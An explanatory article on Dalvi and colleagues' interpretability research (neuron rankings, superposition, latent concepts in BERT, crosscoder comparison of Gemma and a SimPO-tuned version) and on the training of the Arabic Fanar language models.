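In 2021 Antverg and Belinkov (a co-author of the 2019 papers) criticised the usual way of checking a neuron ranking, which is to train a classifier on the top neurons and see how well it does. This check mixes up the quality of the neurons with the quality of the classifier. A classifier can learn a task from badly chosen neurons, and it tends to favour rankings that came from a similar classifier.

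In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) confirmed that high classifier accuracy is weak evidence that a neuron ranking is good. They gave classifiers sets of BERT neurons and tested whether they could tell if a word belonged to a given part of speech. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was 92% with 100 randomly chosen neurons and 98% with the best ranking method.

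They proposed checking whether different methods agree instead. For two lists of top neurons, the overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share five neurons have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. A second score, NeuronVote, measures each method's overlap with a joint ranking that combines the methods' votes. These are the average NeuronVote scores for parts of speech in BERT:

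| Method | How it ranks neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | Difference in average activation | 0.532 |
| Linguistic Correlation Analysis | Probe with L1 and L2 penalties | 0.514 |
| Lasso | Probe with L1 penalty | 0.473 |
| IoU | Overlap between high activation and the property | 0.365 |
| Ridge | Probe with L2 penalty | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | Probe that assumes bell-shaped activations | 0.169 |
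| Random choice | None | 0.021 |

Antverg and Belinkov's Probeless method ranks neurons without training a probe. It compares a neuron's average activation on one kind of word, such as nouns, with its average on other words. Its top neurons still overlapped with those of Linguistic Correlation Analysis by up to 66%, which is good evidence that the 2019 rankings were not mainly a product of the probe. Those rankings were less reliable in BERT's last layer, where the score for Linguistic Correlation Analysis fell to 0.391 while Probeless stayed at 0.515.

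Agreement among the six methods doesn't prove that they found the right neurons. Three of them are linear probes that differ only in their penalties, so they may select the same wrong neurons. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could act as a "lobby". All six also look for neurons that correlate with a property, so they could select exactly the same neurons even if the model never uses those neurons for that property.

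### One neuron, several features

A more basic objection is that single neurons may be the wrong thing to study. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network represents more features (meaningful properties such as "is a month") than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron values. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes with all three features and the second with two, so neither has a single meaning.

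In the earlier translation experiments, Bau and colleagues found that erasing five well-chosen directions did about as much damage as erasing the top 50 neurons.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), on which Sajjad was a senior adviser, credits the 2019 work with automating the search for neurons that represent a concept. It also reports that the field has increasingly moved from studying neurons to studying features, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. It still treats superposition as a hypothesis, since such neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Whatever their cause, these neurons are a problem for Dalvi's methods. Fan and colleagues say that none of the six methods they compared explicitly looks for neurons in superposition.

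Interest in neurons has since partly recovered. Many researchers now look for features with *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons can work as well. About 200 of them accounted almost completely for how the language model Llama 3.1 8B made verbs agree with their subjects in a standard test.

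But these neurons were inside a layer's processing block, where the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately, giving each a distinct role in the computation. When Arora and colleagues used the block's outputs instead, they needed about 100 times as many units. Dalvi's work on BERT used the outputs of whole layers, which also lack this separate treatment, so the new result supports the general idea of studying neurons more than it supports those rankings.

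The latest evidence supports studying small groups of neurons rather than single ones. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same Llama model for neurons that repeatedly worked together across 10 million prompts. One group of six makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, while removing any one had almost no effect. Testing them one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that none of them mattered. Such groups explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of new prompts, so most of the model's behaviour remains unexplained at this level.

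### Why the group studies neurons

Dalvi and colleagues said the work in their 2019 paper was mainly meant to increase trust in AI systems, reduce bias and make models smaller. Trust depends on explanations being true, and the evidence that they are is mixed. In the 2023 NeuroX paper, they warn that most methods for studying neurons rely on correlation and may not reflect the knowledge a model uses to make its predictions.

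The success rate for gender was low, so reducing bias was still a distant goal. The group also hoped to control politeness in the same way, such as the choice between the formal "Sie" and the informal "du" in German.

The work on making models smaller has produced the clearest benefits, although the largest savings came from removing layers rather than individual neurons. Sajjad and colleagues also cite lower carbon emissions as a reason for this work.

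## Latent concepts, model comparison and the Fanar language models

Probes and Linguistic Correlation Analysis can only find properties that somebody has labelled in advance, such as nouns or past-tense verbs. If a model groups words in a way that linguists have no tag for, these methods miss it. Dalvi and his colleagues therefore also used an algorithm to group the words first, and people then worked out what each group had in common.

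### Concepts without labels chosen in advance

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, define a concept loosely as a group of words with a meaningful connection. The words might all be names of ice-hockey teams, for example, or all begin with "anti". The team looked for such groups in three steps:

1. They ran 250,000 sentences of news through BERT and saved each word's representation at every layer. To save memory, they kept only about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words, words that occurred once and words that occurred more than ten times.
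2. For each layer, an algorithm sorted these occurrences into 1,000 clusters with similar representations.
3. Three people looked at a sample of the clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and named the ones that made sense to them.

The clustering algorithm starts with every word occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that are cheapest to merge. The cost of merging clusters A and B is

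cost = (a × b) / (a + b) × (distance between their averages)²

where a and b are the numbers of words in them. Suppose four words have the values 1, 2, 6 and 8 on a single neuron. Merging 1 and 2 costs 0.5, so that happens first. Merging 6 and 8 costs 2 and comes next. Joining the two pairs would cost 30.25, which suggests that they are separate groups.

The algorithm can keep merging clusters until only one is left, so the team had to choose where to stop. After two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters gave unreliable results, they chose 1,000 to avoid both huge mixed groups and tiny ones. This was a practical choice and doesn't mean BERT has 1,000 concepts.

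The annotators examined 279 clusters from BERT's last layer and found 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Their agreement score was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They used 174 different labels, 152 of which described meaning. Many clusters also formed a sensible larger group with their nearest neighbour, such as a cluster of American rock bands and one of British rock bands.

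Some of the groups were much finer than grammatical tags. A part-of-speech tagger gives every number the same tag, but BERT's representations separated decimals used as percentages from decimals used for money. There were also separate groups for land, sea and flying animals.

Some clusters also revealed possible biases. One contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", even where nothing in the sentence indicated anyone's gender. Another grouped names by region of origin. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a system for assessing loans, for instance, should not rely on the background of an applicant's name.

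The team counted a cluster as matching an existing linguistic category when at least 90% of its words had the same tag. Only 30% of the last layer's clusters matched a part of speech, and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. When the team merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech rose to 50%.

They used the same automatic matching to compare layers because labelling every layer by hand would have been impractical. Clusters of words with shared letter sequences were most common at the input and became rarer in higher layers, while matches with grammatical categories were most common in the middle and upper layers. Matches with WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, became less common after the middle layers. This complicates the account from the translation experiments, in which lower layers dealt with word structure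 and higher ones with meaning.

The group also used the clusters as finer categories for its work on neurons. It trained a classifier on the labelled clusters and used it to label almost a million more words, keeping only the classifier's most confident predictions. In a preliminary test with Linguistic Correlation Analysis, 19 neurons were enough to identify Muslim names, compared with 74 for the general category of people.

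The clusters can't be a product of a probe's training but, like probing results, they don't show what information BERT uses. People can also see a pattern in a cluster that has little to do with why its words were grouped.

### Labelling with ChatGPT

The annotators had named 279 clusters from one layer of one model, and extending this to other layers and models by hand would have been very slow. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?* (2023), Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi used ChatGPT to name clusters instead and released a set of 39,000 labelled concepts. People who checked a sample of ChatGPT's labels judged 90.7% acceptable.

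If that rate holds for the whole set, about 3,600 of the labels are wrong. The labels are probably good enough for an overview of what a model represents, but a researcher drawing conclusions from one concept still needs to look at its words.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) later used a similar approach to find out what changes when developers train an existing model further. They compared Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model from Google, with a version that other researchers had tuned with SimPO, a method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

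The SimPO version had scored 20 points above the original overall on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. After the site corrected for style, such as length and formatting, the overall lead fell to 15 points, and a 10-point lead in mathematics became a 12-point deficit. The team wanted to know whether SimPO had improved the model's abilities or mainly its presentation.

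They used a *crosscoder*, a network that describes two models with one shared list of features. It takes the representations h₁ and h₂ that the two models compute for the same word and rebuilds them as

h₁ ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ₁ + b₁  and  h₂ ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ₂ + b₂

Here fⱼ is how active feature j is on that word. It is the same for both models, and zero for most features. Each feature has its own direction in each model, dⱼ₁ and dⱼ₂, while b₁ and b₂ are constants. If a feature matters only to the second model, its direction in the first should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

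Δ = ½ × (1 + (length of dⱼ₂ − length of dⱼ₁) / (the greater of the two lengths))

A feature with equal lengths in both models scores 0.5, and one that exists only in the second model scores 1. A feature with a length of 1 in the first model and 4 in the second scores ½ × (1 + 3/4), or 0.875.

This score can be badly misleading, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Early crosscoders kept the number of active features low with a penalty of fⱼ × (length of dⱼ₁ + length of dⱼ₂), which causes two kinds of error:

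- If a feature matters only a little to the first model, training can reduce its direction there to zero, because that saves more in penalties than it costs in accuracy. The feature then looks exclusive to the second model.
- A crosscoder can represent one shared concept as two features, each apparently exclusive to one model. The penalty is the same either way, so training has no reason to prefer the single shared feature.

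Minder and colleagues tested this on the base and chat versions of a smaller Gemma model. The older kind of crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but one of these errors affected most of them. An alternative, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and doesn't penalise length, so splitting one concept into two features takes up an extra place among those kept. The team also developed a check, Latent Scaling, that measures how much a supposedly exclusive feature helps reconstruct the other model's representations.

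Boughorbel and colleagues already used both BatchTopK and Latent Scaling, so this criticism applies much less to their results than to earlier crosscoder studies.

### What changed under SimPO

In the first comparison, directly between the two chat models, the team found no features exclusive to either. They suggest that SimPO mostly adjusted what was already there. They then trained two new crosscoders to compare each chat model with their shared base model. This time they found 113 features exclusive to the original chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version.

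They sorted these features by collecting texts that strongly activated each one and having Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus assign the features to 30 categories in seven classes. The table gives each class's share of a model's exclusive features. The last column gives feature counts inferred from the published shares, out of 112 for the original model and 89 for SimPO.

| Class | Original (%) | SimPO (%) | Relative change | Features that fit |
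|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6.25 | 8.99 | +43.8% | 7 and 8 |
| Safety and moderation | 16.07 | 21.35 | +32.8% | 18 and 19 |
| Information processing | 16.96 | 17.98 | +6.0% | 19 and 16 |
| Format and structure | 10.71 | 11.24 | +4.9% | 12 and 10 |
| Managing the conversation | 14.29 | 12.36 | −13.5% | 16 and 11 |
| Specialised skills, such as code and mathematics | 28.57 | 23.60 | −17.4% | 32 and 21 |
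| Error handling | 6.25 | 4.49 | −28.1% | 7 and 4 |

The 32.8% rise in safety is therefore a rise in safety features' share of a shorter list, and it doesn't mean that the SimPO model is 32.8% safer. The number of safety features probably rose by just one, from 18 of 112 to 19 of 89. A standard statistical test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.34, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

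The largest changes are in finer categories and are probably based on even fewer features. Instruction-following rose by 151.7%, which is what a doubling would produce with these totals, for example from two features to four. Hallucination detection fell by 68.5%, which fits a drop from four features to one. The team suggests that SimPO may have reduced self-checking in favor of more confident answers, but these counts are too small to establish that.

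Some of the changes fit the LMArena scores. The share of features for code and mathematics fell, and so did the model's lead in both subjects after the correction for style. The rise in the share of language features fits less well, because the model's scores in Japanese and Korean fell. The two lists also come from separately trained crosscoders, so some of the differences may result from that training rather than from SimPO.

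Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that these differences caused the changes in performance. In their own study, Minder and colleagues tested how far the exclusive features could close the gap between the predictions of the base and chat models. A similar test on the SimPO features would provide much stronger evidence than counting them.

### Dalvi's role in Fanar

The four people who wrote the SimPO study also work on Fanar, which Qatar's communications ministry funds. The project exists largely because Arabic has more than 400 million speakers but makes up about 0.5% of the text on the web, compared with 46% for English.

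*Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Fanar. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the list of contributions at the end is the best evidence of who did what. Dalvi led the pre-training of Fanar Prime, one of the two language models, and Sabri Boughorbel led the pre-training of the other, Fanar Star. Dalvi also worked on Fanar Star, evaluation, translation and deployment.

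The two models were a useful test of how to build an Arabic model. The team trained Fanar Star, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), from scratch on about a trillion tokens of Arabic, English and computer code. For Fanar Prime, they used *continual pre-training*: they took Google's Gemma-2-9B, which had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and trained it further on the same new text. These are scores for the finished chat models, with Google's own chat version of Gemma for comparison:

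| Test | Fanar Star | Fanar Prime | Gemma-2-9b-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU (knowledge) | 53.2 | 67.8 | 64.2 |
| OALL (average of Arabic tests) | 48.8 | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| Belebele (reading in Arabic) | 62.0 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge, in English) | 46.8 | 71.0 | 71.7 |

Fanar Prime was far better than Fanar Star and also beat Gemma on the Arabic tests, with almost no loss in English. These scores partly reflect the work of a separate team under Husrev Taha Sencar, which trained both Fanar models to follow instructions after pre-training.

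For the second version, the team did not train a model from scratch. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a single main model, Fanar-27B, with 27 billion parameters. When the report came out in March 2026, Dalvi led all language-model pre-training, with a team of four, and led translation jointly with Durrani. Sencar led the later training stages, the work on reducing false statements, and safety, including a separate filter called FanarGuard. Hamdy Mubarak led data collection.

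### How the team trained Fanar-27B

The team started with Google's Gemma-3-27B because training a model of this size from scratch would have cost far more than they could afford, and Gemma could already process some Arabic. The main risk of continual pre-training is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. To limit this, the team used a very low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small. They chose the settings by experimenting on a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

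Instead of one long run, they did three shorter ones with different mixtures of text:

- Recipe 1 used 50 billion tokens of carefully selected text, 45% Arabic, 45% English and 10% code.
- Recipe 2 used 70 billion tokens in the same proportions, but combined selected text with educational web pages.
- Recipe 3 used 30 billion tokens, half Arabic and half English, and no code. Much of it was English educational text paired with Arabic translations from the team's own system.

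After each recipe came *annealing*, a short phase of 8 billion tokens in which the learning rate fell steadily to zero. The team then merged three of the resulting models by averaging their weights:

final weights = 0.6 × (recipe 1, annealed) + 0.2 × (recipe 2, annealed) + 0.2 × (recipe 3, not annealed)

If a particular weight was 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 in the three models, for example, it became 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.40 in the final one. The table shows the average scores at each stage:

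| Model | Tokens (billions) | Arabic (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | – | 63.32 | 79.99 |
| Recipe 1 | 50 | 63.32 | 80.04 |
| Recipe 1, annealed | +8 | 65.13 | 79.45 |
| Recipe 2 | 70 | 61.14 | 79.95 |
| Recipe 2, annealed | +8 | 64.95 | 79.61 |
| Recipe 3 | 30 | 57.33 | 80.21 |
| Recipe 3, annealed | +8 | 65.59 | 79.73 |
| Merged model | about 166 | 66.62 | 80.10 |

Before annealing, none of the three recipes improved on Gemma's Arabic score, and two made it worse. After annealing, all three scored higher than Gemma, and merging added another percentage point over the best single model. The merged model gained 3.3 points over Gemma in Arabic and kept its English performance. The merge included the recipe 3 model from before annealing, which had the lowest Arabic score. The team found by experiment that this worked better than including the annealed version, but they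 don't explain why.

The training took about 75,000 GPU hours, or roughly 12 days if all 256 of the project's Nvidia H100 processors had run at once.

The report's abstract puts the amount of text at about 120 billion tokens, but its results table gives about 166 billion, the sum of the stages that went into the merged model. The lower figure equals the total for recipes 1 and 2 without annealing. It might also be a count of distinct text, since the recipes reuse some of the same material. The report describes 120 billion as an eightfold reduction from the trillion tokens of Fanar 1.0. With the higher figure, the reduction is about sixfold.

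Abbas and colleagues also report that Fanar-27B scores 7.3 points higher than Fanar Prime on ArabicMMLU and 7.6 points higher on the English MMLU. But Fanar-27B is three times as large and starts from a newer version of Gemma, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of the new training method. The comparison with Gemma-3-27B is a better test of what Dalvi's team added.

### FanarShaheen

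The other area Dalvi helps to lead is translation, which is both a service for users and a source of Arabic training text. FanarShaheen consists of two models, one for translating English into Arabic and one for Arabic into English. The team made them by training an intermediate Fanar model, based on Meta's Llama-3-8B, on about 4.5 billion tokens of translated text.

FanarShaheen averaged 25.1 BLEU on English-to-Arabic tests that included news, medical text and talks, compared with 16.1 for Fanar-27B when simply asked to translate. It had the highest average of the systems tested, which included Google Translate. Part of the gap with Fanar-27B may exist because Fanar-27B paraphrases more, which lowers its BLEU score. The team also found that Fanar-27B sometimes changed the meaning, so a specialised translator still seems worthwhile.

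### How sovereign is Fanar?

The Fanar 2.0 report calls the platform "sovereign" and says it doesn't depend on external AI providers. That is a fair description of how it runs. QCRI has its own copy of every model in the system, so a foreign company can't cut off QCRI's access or change a model without its agreement.

It is less accurate as a description of where the models came from. Fanar-27B starts from Google's weights, and most of its knowledge comes from training that Google designed and paid for. The team also used closed models from outside companies to prepare some of its data, including Google's Gemini to translate examples that train Fanar to use software tools. Abbas and colleagues are open about this and argue that building on published weights makes such a project possible for a small team. For Fanar 3.0, they plan to explore training a new model from scratch, which would remove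 the limits of someone else's design but, they say, will require a much larger collection of good Arabic text.
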